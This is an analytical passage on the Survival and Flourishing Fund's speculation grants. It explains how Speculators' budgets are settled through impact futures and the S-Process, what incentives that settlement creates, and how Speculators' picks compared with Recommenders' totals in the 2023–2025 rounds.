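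SFF does not name the Speculator behind any grant on the list, so readers can't tell whether an organization's multiple grants came from the same person. The Language Model Safety Fund received grants of $150,000 and $190,000, the Effective Institutions Project received three grants, and 1Day Sooner, which advocates for volunteers in medical trials, received two. SFF also lists the purpose of every grant as general support, even the Mathcamp grant, which Aaronson had specified was for COVID testing. Without his blog posts, nobody outside SFF could tell that he had chosen all eight education grants, or why.

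Aaronson spent his whole budget within weeks, but the other Speculators' listed grants total only about $1.5 million, compared with their combined starting budgets of roughly $3.8 million. Perhaps they preferred to wait for better applicants. The list may also be incomplete, since Powderhouse is missing from it.

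## How a Speculator's budget is settled after a round

A Speculator who has spent their whole budget, as Aaronson had by February 2022, can't approve more grants until the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) adds money back. SFF does this after a round, once the Recommenders have evaluated the applications behind the grants. Mowshowitz writes that a Speculator gets the money back "or even more" if the Recommenders think a grant was high value. SFF has published the formulas for calculating the amount, with an example.

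### From a grant to an impact future

In the example, Alice spends $50,000 of her $200,000 budget on the Beta Institute. Besides the deduction from Beta's later funding, SFF records an impact future for $50,000.

SFF likens an impact future to a stock future, a contract whose payoff depends on what a share is worth at a later date. Alice commits part of her budget now and learns only after the round how much of it she gets back. SFF also describes settlement as "buying back", as if Tallinn were buying the finished grant from Alice and paying her in budget instead of cash.

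The amount she gets back depends on how valuable the Recommenders think Beta's first $50,000 was, rather than on the total they recommend for Beta. Two organisations might each end the round with $120,000, one because the Recommenders valued its first dollars very highly and the other because they valued all of its dollars fairly highly. A Speculator who gave $50,000 to the first organisation would get more back than one who gave $50,000 to the second.

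### How SFF values the grant

SFF values a grant by running the S-Process software again in what it calls "evaluation mode". Once everyone's numbers are in the software, SFF can easily rerun a round with different settings. For example, SFF simulated an extra $5 million for its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, to show other donors where more money could go.

In evaluation mode, SFF counts the most valuable dollar of Tallinn's money in the round as $1 and measures every other dollar against it. A dollar that is 60% as valuable counts as 60 cents. The first-dollar value of a grant is the sum of these values. For a grant of g dollars,

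f = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_g,

where v₁ is the value of the first dollar to the organisation, v₂ is the value of the second, and so on. SFF caps these values at 1, so f can't be larger than g.

Suppose the first dollar to an organisation is worth 1, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. Over the first $50,000, the value falls from 1 to 0.875 and averages 0.9375, so a $50,000 grant has a first-dollar value of 46,875. Over the first $200,000, the value falls to 0.5 and averages 0.75, so a $200,000 grant to the same organisation has a first-dollar value of 150,000. The larger grant costs four times as much but has only 3.2 times the first-dollar value.

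For few organisations does the value of each extra dollar fall in a straight line, and Recommenders can now describe that decline more precisely. In 2021, according to Mowshowitz, a Recommender could enter only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which to stop and how much the line between them curved. By 2024, Recommenders could build the function from several straight segments, for example to say that an organisation should get $100,000 with very high priority and little or nothing more. A $100,000 speculation grant would then keep nearly all of its value at settlement, while a $200,000 grant would keep not much more than half.

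With several Recommenders, the value of a dollar also depends on how much Tallinn trusts each of them to direct his money. SFF says it combines his marginal value functions with theirs, but it doesn't give the formula. Recommenders may publish their own numbers, but an outsider would need everyone's, including Tallinn's, to work out what a grant was worth.

SFF also switches off two of Tallinn's settings for this run, a discount factor and an option to "hold funding", but doesn't define either. The second presumably lets him keep money in an ordinary round when the remaining uses for it look too weak. If so, switching it off makes sense, because he has already spent the money on the speculation grant and can no longer hold it.

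The values come from the Recommenders' opinions during the round. SFF doesn't let them change their numbers after the final meeting, which may be only a few months after the grant, and it doesn't generally track what organisations do with their money afterwards. If the Beta Institute makes an important discovery or collapses two years later, the published procedure has no step for revising Alice's credit.

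### Why SFF removes other Funders

Tallinn sometimes shares the role of Funder, as he did in the second round of 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, already had a speculation grant of $577,000. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the round's recommendations for it were $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute and only $60,000 from Tallinn through SFF.

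Tallinn's share in the round may have been small only because the other Funder was giving so much, so the speculation grant was not necessarily a mistake, even though it was almost ten times that share. As a rough illustration, if the first dollar to the Centre were worth 1 and the value of each further dollar fell in a straight line to zero at $1 million, the $577,000 grant would be worth about 410,500 counted from the first dollar. If the simulator counted the other Funder's $769,000 first, only the next $231,000 would have any value, and the grant would be worth about 26,700.

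SFF avoids this by removing other Funders from the evaluation. It doesn't give a reason, but the rule seems fair to Speculators, who have to decide before they know what another donor will do. Tallinn pays for speculation grants, and the rule also keeps the evaluation with people whose judgement he has chosen to follow. Another Funder might give more weight to different Recommenders.

The published rule doesn't cover every case of shared funding. A separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran alongside the 2023 round with its own Recommenders, and Tallinn was its largest Funder. SFF entered the Lightspeed amounts into its own round to avoid giving applicants too much. The organisation Orthogonal had a speculation grant of $275,000 and a Lightspeed recommendation of $493,000, and SFF's Recommenders added nothing. Since the Lightspeed money was also Tallinn's, removing other Funders might have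 left it in the simulation. The speculation grant could then have scored badly because Lightspeed's Recommenders had already recommended funding. SFF hasn't said how it handled this.

### Speculators who are also Recommenders

If Alice is also a Recommender in the round, SFF recuses her from evaluating any grant she approved as a Speculator. It removes her values from the simulation and uses only the other Recommenders' values. Without this rule, she could raise her own budget by approving a grant in March and rating it the best in the round in August.

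The rule affects quite a few people. SFF's public list of Speculators, which dates from February 2025, includes five Recommenders from 2025 and four of the six named for 2024. The four may not all have been Speculators during the 2024 round.

Recusal can leave a Speculator with a smaller budget. Suppose Alice made a speculation grant to Beta, and she and Bob are the only Recommenders with an opinion on Beta. Alice values each of its first 50,000 dollars at 0.9, and Bob values each at 0.3. Alice may direct a lot of money to Beta in the round, because the S-Process lets one enthusiastic Recommender fund an organisation. But SFF uses only Bob's values to settle her speculation grant, so the first-dollar value is 15,000 instead of the 45,000 that Alice's values would give.

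Recusal matters most when a few people direct a lot of money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the three Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million in 2025. Two of them, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, were on the public list of Speculators. If either had approved a speculation grant to an organisation that only the Freedom Track supported, recusal would have removed one of the three people most likely to value it. A large recommendation in SFF's list therefore doesn't guarantee that the Speculator did well at settlement.

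Alice still has some influence despite her recusal. Recommenders adjust their values after talking to each other, so Bob's 0.3 might have been 0.1 if Alice hadn't argued for Beta. Some of that influence may be useful, since she has probably studied Beta more closely than anyone else in the meeting. She also still evaluates other Speculators' grants, and their values affect her credit through the total.

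Alice's values may also affect settlement through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, the simulated evaluator that averages everyone's values. If she rated Beta at 0.9 and eleven colleagues each rated it at 0.3, the average would be 0.35 with her and 0.3 without her. SFF says that it purges her values "from the system", which suggests that it leaves her out of the average too, but its description of settlement doesn't mention the simulated evaluator.

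### Turning value into budget

After valuing every speculation grant, SFF adds up the values. Tallinn then chooses the settlement budget, the total that SFF will return to all Speculators. If f is the first-dollar value of one grant, F is the total for all the grants and B is the settlement budget, then

credit = f × B / F.

Each grant gets the same share of the settlement budget as it has of the total value. For a Speculator with one grant of g dollars to settle,

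new budget = old budget − g + f × B / F.

In SFF's example, the Recommenders value Alice's $50,000 grant at 33,000, and Tallinn sets B at three times F. Her credit is 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget becomes

$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

A multiplier of three is generous, even though it applies to the value of the grants, which is normally less than their cost. If every other grant were as good as Alice's, F would be 66% of the money spent and B would be 198% of it, so Tallinn would put back almost twice what the Speculators had given away. With a multiplier of 1.5, Alice would get $49,500 for the same grant, leaving her with slightly less than she started with.

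Grants are measured against the best dollar in the round, so a single brilliant application would make all the others look worse. This would barely change how a fixed settlement budget is divided. If the best dollar were twice as good, the first-dollar values of all the other grants would halve, and so would nearly all of F. A grant's share would change only if it had contained the best dollar or if the cap had affected its value. The choice of unit matters more if Tallinn sets B as a multiple of F, as he does in the example, because a fall in F then shrinks the settlement budget too.

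Tallinn can set the settlement budget at any amount or let the S-Process choose it, though SFF doesn't explain how the S-Process would do so. The Speculators' combined budget grows if the settlement budget is more than the total of the grants being settled and shrinks if it is less. The organisations in the 2025 list had $7.67 million in speculation grants between them, more than a third of the roughly $20 million that Speculators had in February of that year. If SFF settled all of those grants together, the settlement budget had to be at least $7.67 million to keep the combined budget from shrinking. The minimum was probably higher, because the list leaves out organisations that got a speculation grant but then no recommendation. SFF's 2025 announcement doesn't include the settlement budget.

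### When a budget grows

Suppose three Speculators have made one grant each, for a total of $160,000, and Tallinn sets the settlement budget at the same amount. The first-dollar values add up to 62,500, so each unit of value earns $160,000 / 62,500 = $2.56 of credit.

| Grant | First-dollar value | Value per dollar granted | Credit | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 33,000 | 0.66 | about $84,500 | +$34,500 |
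| $100,000 | 20,000 | 0.20 | about $51,200 | −$48,800 |
| $10,000 | 9,500 | 0.95 | about $24,300 | +$14,300 |

The $100,000 grant has the second-highest value in the pool, but its Speculator loses almost half of the money spent. The $10,000 grant has the lowest value and more than doubles its Speculator's money. What counts is the value per dollar granted. A budget grows if the credit is more than the cost of the grant:

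f × B / F > g.

Dividing both sides by g and by B / F gives the break-even condition:

f / g > F / B.

In this pool, F / B is 62,500 / 160,000, or about 0.39. The grants valued at 0.66 and 0.95 per dollar are above that, and the one valued at 0.20 is below it.

Tallinn can change the break-even value by changing the settlement budget. If he returned only $80,000, the break-even value would double to about 0.78, and only the Speculator behind the $10,000 grant would gain. If he returned $320,000, it would fall to about 0.195, and all three Speculators' budgets would grow, with the one behind the $100,000 grant gaining $2,400. The Recommenders' opinions would be the same in all three cases, so a Speculator's budget may have grown because the Speculator chose well or because Tallinn returned more money that year.

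If G is the total granted, the changes in all the budgets add up to B − G. When the settlement budget B equals G, these changes add up to zero and F / B is the average value per dollar across the pool. Speculators whose grants are above that average gain budget, and those below it lose the same amount in total. In the table, the gains of $34,500 and $14,300 add up to the loss of $48,800.

As a result, a Speculator can lose budget because someone else did well. Suppose the Recommenders had valued the $100,000 grant at 60,000 instead of 20,000 and kept their opinions of the other two. F would rise to 102,500, and each unit of value would earn about $1.56 instead of $2.56. The Speculator behind the $50,000 grant would get about $51,500 instead of $84,500. To reward all Speculators for a good year, Tallinn would have to increase the settlement budget.

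### How long the money stays spent

SFF settles a grant in a round only if the Speculator approved it by that round's deadline, which was 6 May for the Main Round of 2026. SFF doesn't say exactly when it updates the budgets. If it updates them soon after the recommendations, which SFF expected in September, a Speculator who approved a grant on 5 May would wait four or five months for the credit.

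SFF settles grants approved after the deadline in the following round. If the 2027 round follows the same calendar, a Speculator who approved a Main Round grant on 7 May 2026 will wait about 16 months for settlement. Approving the grant two days earlier would have shortened the wait by a year. In 2022, when SFF held two rounds, missing the deadline would have added only about six months.

The Speculator can't spend the money during that time. Suppose two Speculators each spend their last $100,000 on equally good grants, and each grant earns exactly $100,000 back. The one who approved on 5 May can spend the money again in autumn 2026 and have that second grant settled in 2027, while the one who approved on 7 May has nothing to spend until autumn 2027. The formula adds no interest for the longer wait, and the 7 May grant is also settled under the values and settlement budget of a round that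 nobody has planned yet.

Speculators can use the themed rounds to shorten the wait for some grants. For example, a Speculator who missed the Main Round deadline with a suitable animal charity could send it to the animal welfare round by 8 July instead of waiting for 2027.

### What the published rules leave open

SFF has described how it currently intends to settle Speculators' budgets, but it doesn't treat the description as binding. The description also leaves out several details that could affect a Speculator's credit.

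SFF's published formula leaves unclear how to value grants from more than one Speculator to the same organisation. Suppose that Alice and Carol each give Beta $50,000, and that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line from 1 to zero at $100,000. The first $50,000 is worth 37,500 and the second is worth 12,500, for a total of 50,000. SFF could give the higher value to whoever approved first, or split the total so that each grant is worth 25,000. If it applied the formula literally to each grant, it would count Beta's first $50,000 twice and value the two grants at 75,000. The extra 25,000 would raise F and reduce every other Speculator's credit.

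This may have happened as early as 2022, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for that year includes three grants to the Effective Institutions Project, which could have come from different people. In 2025, the Secure AI Project had $520,000 in speculation grants, more than the typical Speculator's budget of $400,000, so it probably had several backers.

The rules are also unclear about how to value a grant that is larger than the round's recommendation. SFF defines the value of Alice's grant as the value of the first $50,000 "recommended for the Beta Institute". If the simulator recommends only $30,000, SFF might treat the other $20,000 as worthless or give it whatever lower value the Recommenders put on it. For example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had $235,000 in speculation grants in 2025 and a recommendation of $85,000. If the evaluation run gave the same figure and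 SFF ignored the dollars above it, the grants would be worth at most 85,000, or 0.36 per dollar, even if the Recommenders valued each of the first $85,000 as highly as any dollar in the round.

SFF sets an upper limit of 1 on the value of a dollar but doesn't mention a lower limit. A commenter on SFF's forum notice considered the case where a first-dollar value can't be negative, in which Alice could lose at most the $50,000 she had spent. If SFF allowed negative values, a grant that the Recommenders thought harmful could cost her more.

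SFF last updated its description of settlement in February 2025, which leaves open how two newer features of the rounds affect it. One is the boost for applicants who accept matching pledges. If it also applies in evaluation mode, a Speculator can get more credit because an applicant agreed to raise money elsewhere.

The themed rounds of 2026 raise the question of whether SFF should settle them together or separately, because each has its own Recommenders and its own most valuable dollar. If SFF pools all the year's grants, the best climate dollar and the best AI safety dollar both count as $1, although no Recommender has compared them. If it settles each round separately, some pools could be very small. In a pool with a single grant, f equals F, so the Speculator receives the entire settlement budget as long as the grant's value is above zero.

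## What the budget rule rewards and where it can fail

A Speculator's budget depends on how the next round's Recommenders value each grant, so a Speculator who wanted a bigger budget would try to guess, months ahead, what those Recommenders will like. The organisation's later achievements have little effect on the budget, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) settles the grant before most results are in.

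### Guessing what the panel will like

Speculators have an incentive to predict the Recommenders' preferences, but they usually don't know who will be on the panel. Someone who works on the S-Process made both points in a comment on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*. Speculators can still make a partial guess, since three (Watson, Mowshowitz and Solaiman) of the six Recommenders whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund named for 2024 served again in 2025.

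The choice of panel can greatly affect how much Speculators get back. In 2025, the three Freedom Track Recommenders accounted for $504,000 of the $516,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Encode, an AI policy group. Speculators had already given Encode $234,000. If SFF had picked three other people for that track, those Speculators might have got much less back for the same decision.

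Luck also affects the credit because the panel works in a hurry. Mowshowitz says he put most organisations in the middle of his ranking and spent little more time on them. Suppose the break-even value is 0.4, so that each unit of first-dollar value earns $2.50 of credit. A $20,000 grant then returns $20,000 if the panel values it at 0.4 per dollar and $25,000 at 0.5. The difference between those two scores probably means very little for an application that most Recommenders read once.

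SFF still has good reasons to set budgets this way. Tallinn already lets the panel direct his money, so a Speculator who predicts the panel's decisions well gets money sooner to organisations that Tallinn would have funded anyway, which was the purpose of the programme. The rule also adds little work, because the Recommenders have to evaluate the applications in any case.

Waiting for results might not work much better. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* argues that the real test in AI safety is whether the arrival of very powerful AI goes well, and that we will learn the answer too late to guide grants. On this view, the best a funder can do is ask people who understand the strategy and the technology. SFF applies the same rule to AI safety as to a maths camp or a food charity, where the argument is much weaker because a year or two of results could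 show a good deal.

Early settlement also protects Speculators whose good bets fail. If the Recommenders agree in September that a long shot is worth funding, the Speculator keeps the credit even if the project collapses in December.

### Unusual projects

The rule is hardest on projects that a Speculator understands and the panel does not. Suppose a Speculator has two requests for $50,000 and thinks the projects are equally good. The conventional one will almost certainly get a value of 0.6 per dollar. The unusual one has a 25% chance of finding a Recommender who loves it, which would bring its value to 0.9, and otherwise it will get 0.1. Its expected value is

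0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

With a break-even value of 0.4, the conventional grant returns $75,000 and the unusual one returns $37,500 on average.

The gap compounds. Suppose two Speculators start with $400,000 each, spend everything in every round and each fund only one kind of project. If the break-even value stays at 0.4, then after three rounds the one who funds conventional projects has $1.35 million and the one who funds unusual projects has about $169,000 on average. This would happen even if neither cared about their budget. The rule influences what Speculators choose, and it also moves money towards those whose taste already matches the panel's.

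The real effect is probably smaller, because the S-Process suits projects with one strong supporter. In 2025, two or more Recommenders publicly disendorsed the recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the company was still recommended for $667,000, more than twice the $305,000 it had in speculation grants. A Speculator can evidently back something controversial without winning over the whole panel.

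A project that nobody on the panel has time to understand is at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz was most confident when he had one signal that was very hard to fake, such as impressive work he could verify or an endorsement from someone he trusted. He admitted that this favours insiders and apologised to applicants whose projects needed more investigation than he could give them. He also thinks funders take too few risks on work like abstract mathematics, which will probably lead nowhere but might matter enormously. A Speculator who has spent a week on such a project may know more about it than the panel does, and may lose budget for funding it.

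Mowshowitz mentions retroactive funding as a possible remedy. Donors would reward big successes after the fact, but he says there has been little enthusiasm for doing this at the necessary scale. SFF could try a small version by reviewing a few old grants each year and adding to the budgets of Speculators whose unpopular picks had turned out well. It would first have to start tracking what grantees do with the money.

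### Speculators on the panel

Five of the Recommenders named for 2025 were also on SFF's public list of Speculators: Mowshowitz, Watson, Solaiman, Gyevnár and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Recusal stops them from giving their own speculation grants high marks. It also removes much of the advantage of being on the panel, because Recommenders can predict their own opinions best, and those opinions no longer count.

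They still know more about their colleagues than other Speculators do. Anyone who attended several three-hour meetings with Watson and Mowshowitz in 2024 would have had a fair idea of what the two might like in 2025.

Recusal doesn't stop a Speculator's reputation from affecting the score either. Speculators are supposed to notify each other of their decisions, so a Recommender who is also a Speculator may know who approved a grant. If the Recommender trusts that person, the approval itself becomes a reason to rate the organisation highly, and SFF then uses that rating to judge the grant.

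A Recommender could also gain by marking down other people's grants, since Speculators share one settlement budget, but the incentive is small. Suppose the pool is $7.67 million, Tallinn returns the same amount, and the grants average 0.4 per dollar. Alice's $200,000 of average grants would earn her $200,000 of credit. If she lowered the total value of everyone else's grants by 1%, her credit would rise by about $2,000. To do that, she would have to misstate her views on many organisations and so misdirect her own share of the round, which Mowshowitz put at around $1 million for one Recommender.

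A more serious problem is that the two groups may think alike. Tallinn and SFF help choose both. If both groups know the same researchers and share the same assumptions, they may both favor a weak project or overlook a strong one, and settlement will not reveal the mistake. SFF says it brings new Recommenders with different viewpoints into each annual round, which should help somewhat.

### Small grants and large ones

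The formula gives a better return per dollar on small grants, because an organisation's first dollars are normally its most valuable. Suppose the value of each further dollar to an organisation falls in a straight line from 1 to zero at $200,000. The average value per dollar of a grant of g dollars is then

1 − g / 400,000.

The table shows what a Speculator would gain from one grant to this hypothetical organisation if the break-even value were 0.4.

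| Grant | Average value per dollar | Credit | Gain in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.975 | $24,375 | $14,375 |
| $50,000 | 0.875 | $109,375 | $59,375 |
| $100,000 | 0.75 | $187,500 | $87,500 |
| $120,000 | 0.70 | $210,000 | $90,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.50 | $250,000 | $50,000 |

The $10,000 grant returns the most per dollar, but the total gain keeps growing until the grant reaches $120,000. At that point the next dollar is worth 0.4, so it earns back exactly what it costs, and each dollar beyond that reduces the budget.

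The best grant size therefore depends on whether the Speculator is short of money or of good organisations. With $400,000 to spend and forty equally promising organisations, forty grants of $10,000 would return $975,000, while four grants of $100,000 would return $750,000. A Speculator who knew of only three good organisations would do better to give each of them $120,000.

Spreading money thinly is often sensible. If an organisation's first $10,000 does more good than its tenth, forty organisations should each get some before any gets a lot. But a small grant doesn't help a group that needs $100,000 in April to hire two people.

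The software makes this worse for projects that need a minimum sum. The developer who commented on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* explained that the software does not let a Recommender's value function rise, so later dollars can't be valued more than earlier ones. Suppose a laboratory needs a $100,000 machine. The first $99,999 is worthless without the last dollar, but a Recommender can't enter that. The nearest option is to give all 100,000 dollars the same value, say 0.6. A Speculator who gave the laboratory $10,000 would then get the same return per dollar as one who had paid for the whole machine, even if the laboratory never raised the rest.

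Speculators don't seem to follow this incentive very closely. In the 2025 list, 34 of the 82 recipients with speculation grants received $30,000 or less, and together they received about 10% of the money. The 24 that received $100,000 or more got 71%. Some of those larger totals may combine grants from several speculators, but the money is still far more concentrated than it would be if everyone were trying to make as many minimum-size grants as possible.

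### A harmful gamble

In December 2022, a commenter on SFF's forum notice described a way the rule might reward harm. The commenter had co-written *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, which makes the same case against impact markets, a broader type of funding. In an impact market, as *Impact Markets* explains, people with an idea for a charitable project sell shares in it to investors who hope to profit. If the project succeeds, a donor buys the impact, which repays the investors.

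Investors gain from a success but lose no more from a disaster than from a harmless failure, because the shares are worth nothing in both cases. The discussion below *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* includes the example of a project that does more harm than good on average but has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its shares will be worth $1 million. The shares are therefore worth $100,000 today, so investors may fund the project even if they all expect it to do harm. The team building one such market replied that prize contests have long had the same flaw.

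The commenter applied this reasoning to speculation grants. Suppose a project could cause extreme accidental harm but has a 10% chance of being valued, in the next round, far above all the other speculation grants combined. If first-dollar values can't be negative, the Speculator risks only the cost of the grant. The reward is largest when every other Speculator has refused to fund the project, because the one who funds it doesn't have to share the credit. SFF did not reply under the notice and doesn't discuss the problem in its description of settlement.

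Donors in an impact market pay once they know the result, whereas SFF's Recommenders often have to judge a project while its outcome is still uncertain. If they take the risk of harm seriously, they will value the grant at little or nothing. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* considers a similar remedy, in which donors would pay no more than a project's expected value at the start. It objects that donors may not stick to such a rule, and that people who have seen a gamble succeed tend to underestimate how dangerous it was. A Recommender who learns of an early success could make the same mistake.

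A Speculator might also fund a project because of who could be on the panel instead of the project's merits. For example, a dangerous idea could have a 10% chance of reaching a panel with one member who loves it, and that member's support may be enough to get it funded.

### How much the gamble could pay

In a hypothetical case, the pool is $7.67 million, the amount that recipients in the 2025 list had in speculation grants, and Tallinn returns the same amount. One grant is a $50,000 gamble with a 10% chance of success and no value if it fails. The other grants have an average first-dollar value of 0.4 per dollar, which adds up to about 3.05 million.

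If the gamble succeeds and every dollar of it is as good as the best dollar in the round, its first-dollar value is 50,000, the most the cap allows, and it earns the Speculator about $124,000. A 10% chance of that is worth $12,400, so the Speculator loses about $37,600 on average. The gamble would need about a 40% chance of success to break even.

The cap gives much less protection if the gamble sets a new standard for the best dollar. Suppose it proves 100 times better than the previous best. SFF measures every dollar against the best one, so the value of all the other grants drops from 3.05 million to about 30,500. The gamble still counts as 50,000, but that is now 62% of the total. Its credit is

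50,000 / (50,000 + 30,500) × $7.67 million ≈ $4.8 million.

A 10% chance of that is worth about $480,000, and the grant cost $50,000. The gamble can be worthwhile even if it is far less than 100 times better.

| Value compared with the previous best dollar | Credit if the gamble succeeds | Average credit at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $124,000 | $12,400 |
| 4.25 times | $500,000 | $50,000 |
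| 10 times | $1.08 million | $108,000 |
| 100 times | $4.8 million | $480,000 |

The Speculator breaks even on average if a project is valued at just over four times the previous best. A keen Recommender could easily think one project is five times better than anything else in the round, though the other Recommenders' opinions might dilute that view.

SFF's wording leaves some doubt about whether this could happen. SFF caps a dollar's value at 1, which would be unnecessary if the best dollar always counted as 1. It may therefore set the unit differently in some cases, for instance before it removes a recused Speculator's values. If the gamble's own dollars did not set the unit, the cap would hold them at 1 and the credit would stay at about $124,000.

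How Tallinn sets the settlement budget also matters. In SFF's example, he returns three times the total first-dollar value. That rule would return 3 × $50,000 = $150,000 on the gamble that proved 100 times better, or $15,000 on average, so the gamble would not be worth making. But the other Speculators, who had granted $7.62 million, would share only about $91,000, and Tallinn would surely want to give them more.

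### What could stop it

Speculators have less reason to gamble than investors do, because none of the money is theirs. They must also notify the other speculators, which may prompt someone to object before the grant goes out, and Survival and Flourishing Corp can refuse to facilitate it. That refusal is the best protection against the harm itself, because settlement comes after the money has gone out.

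Reputation is a weaker check, because it works only among people who know who made the grant, and SFF doesn't publish that.

Tallinn can prevent the windfall. He would presumably notice if one $50,000 grant was about to take 62% of the settlement budget, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not treat its rules as binding. A Speculator would be unwise to count on $4.8 million, almost ten times the average budget, when SFF could change the rule before paying it. The drawback is that a Speculator who found an excellent and perfectly safe project could not count on the full reward either.

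SFF could also let values fall below zero. People discussing impact markets made similar proposals, such as requiring investors to put up collateral that they would lose if the project did harm. A Speculator's remaining budget could serve as collateral, but it may be too small. Suppose a Speculator with a typical $400,000 makes the $50,000 gamble and would lose the other $350,000 if it failed. With a 90% chance of failure, the average loss would be $315,000. Even with the cost of the grant added, that is less than the $480,000 average credit from a gamble that might prove 100 times better than the previous best.

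A limit on gains would work better. If no grant could earn more than five times its cost, a $50,000 grant with a 10% chance of success would return at most $25,000 on average. The limit would not deter a Speculator who saw a 30% chance of success, but it would make the long shots that worried the commenter unprofitable.

### Habryka's alternative

Habryka has chosen a simpler rule for his own platform. A person who gives a project $10,000 between rounds gets that sum back from the first $10,000 the next round allocates to the project (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Funders can then increase the budgets of people who made especially good grants and partly refund those whose grants almost qualified.

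Repayment dollar for dollar removes the advantage of small grants. Someone who gives $100,000 gets all of it back as long as the round allocates at least $100,000 to the project. It also stops automatically rewarding the harmful gamble, because a $50,000 grant returns at most $50,000 unless a funder decides to add more, so a 10% chance of success would be worth only $5,000. Refunds for near misses should reduce what someone loses by backing an unusual project that the evaluators almost liked.

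The grantor still has to predict what the evaluators will want. By default, an excellent choice earns no more than an acceptable one, so money moves towards the best grantors only if funders deliberately move it. SFF's formula moves it automatically, which is useful if the panel's judgement is good but risky if one extreme opinion can determine where most of the pool goes.

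## How the picks fared in published rounds

After each round, SFF publishes a table of the organisations it recommended, with any speculation grants beside the Recommenders' total. These tables are the best public evidence of whether Recommenders agreed with Speculators. SFF gives the overall sums but not the medians or the number of recipients with speculation grants, so most of the figures below come from counting and adding up the tables' rows.

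| | Second round of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations recommended by SFF | 34 | 80 | 88 |
| Of these, with speculation grants | 10 | 71 | 82 |
| Total speculation grants | $3.70 million | $4.83 million | $7.67 million |
| Median per organisation | $262,500 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Organisations given more than the recommendation | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total excess | $1.73 million | $0.85 million | $0.59 million |
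| Excess as a share of speculation grants | 47% | 18% | 8% |

For the earliest round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed its own recommendations alongside those of Lightspeed Grants. Orthogonal and the conference venue Wytham Abbey received speculation grants and Lightspeed money but nothing from SFF's Recommenders. The first column includes both in every figure except the two counts at the top.

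The share of recipients with speculation grants rose from 29% to 89% and then 93%, mostly because SFF made the grants an entry requirement in 2024. The number of listed organisations that speculators funded rose from 12 to 71, but speculators spent only about 30% more on them. The median speculation grant fell because so many of the new grants were just large enough to get an organisation into the round. It doubled in 2025, when such small grants were less common.

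In 2024 and 2025 together, 153 recipients had speculation grants. For 139 of them, the Recommenders endorsed at least as much money as the Speculators had given, and for 43, at least ten times as much. The largest multiple in 2025 was for PIBBSS, a research organisation with a $20,000 speculation grant and a $1,014,000 recommendation. These multiples are less impressive than they look, because a $10,000 or $20,000 grant is easy to exceed.

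### Where Speculators gave more than the Recommenders

The other 14 cases, seven in each year, involve 12 organisations.

| Year | Organisation | Speculation grants | Recommendation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab | $480,000 | $32,000 | $448,000 |
| 2024 | Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $260,000 | $53,000 | $207,000 |
| 2024 | Effective Institutions Project | $210,000 | $145,000 | $65,000 |
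| 2024 | Palladium Magazine | $100,000 | $42,000 | $58,000 |
| 2024 | Technology Strategy Roleplay | $49,256 | $9,000 | $40,256 |
| 2024 | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $170,000 | $154,000 | $16,000 |
| 2024 | AI Safety Info | $60,000 | $47,000 | $13,000 |
| 2025 | Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| 2025 | Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $144,911 |
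| 2025 | Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| 2025 | The Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| 2025 | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 2025 | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 2025 | James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |

Most of the disagreements were about how much an organisation should get. The Recommenders endorsed at least three-fifths of the money in nine of the 14 cases and less than half in the other five. They recommended $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which had the largest speculation total of 2025, and this was still more than most organisations received.

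Large grants were much more likely to exceed the Recommenders' recommendation. This happened for ten of the 35 recipients with at least $100,000 in speculation grants, but only four of the 118 with less. This is partly arithmetic, since the Recommenders need to recommend only $10,000 to match a $10,000 grant. It also means that Speculators who make large grants take a real risk of disagreeing with the panel, and that those who give the minimum rarely learn whether the panel would have disagreed with a larger grant.

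### Why the excess fell

The excess fell from 47% of the listed speculation money in late 2023 to 8% in 2025, but this doesn't show that Speculators got better at choosing.

Tallinn's $1 million grant to MIT accounts for $777,000 of the $2.51 million excess that SFF reported for 2023, because the Recommenders had endorsed only $223,000 for MIT. The other $1.73 million came from speculation grants. The largest part, about $539,000, went to the training programme now called MATS, which received $885,000 from Speculators. Grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Oxford China Policy Lab count towards the excess only because the Future of Life Institute was paying for them. Without those two, the excess from speculation grants would be $1.20 million, or about a third of the speculation money.

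The rounds also grew. SFF's Recommenders endorsed $9.16 million in late 2023, $19.01 million in 2024 and $34.33 million in 2025. SFF had expected to distribute only $10 million to $20 million in 2025. With more money, the Recommenders can endorse funding they would have turned down in a smaller round.

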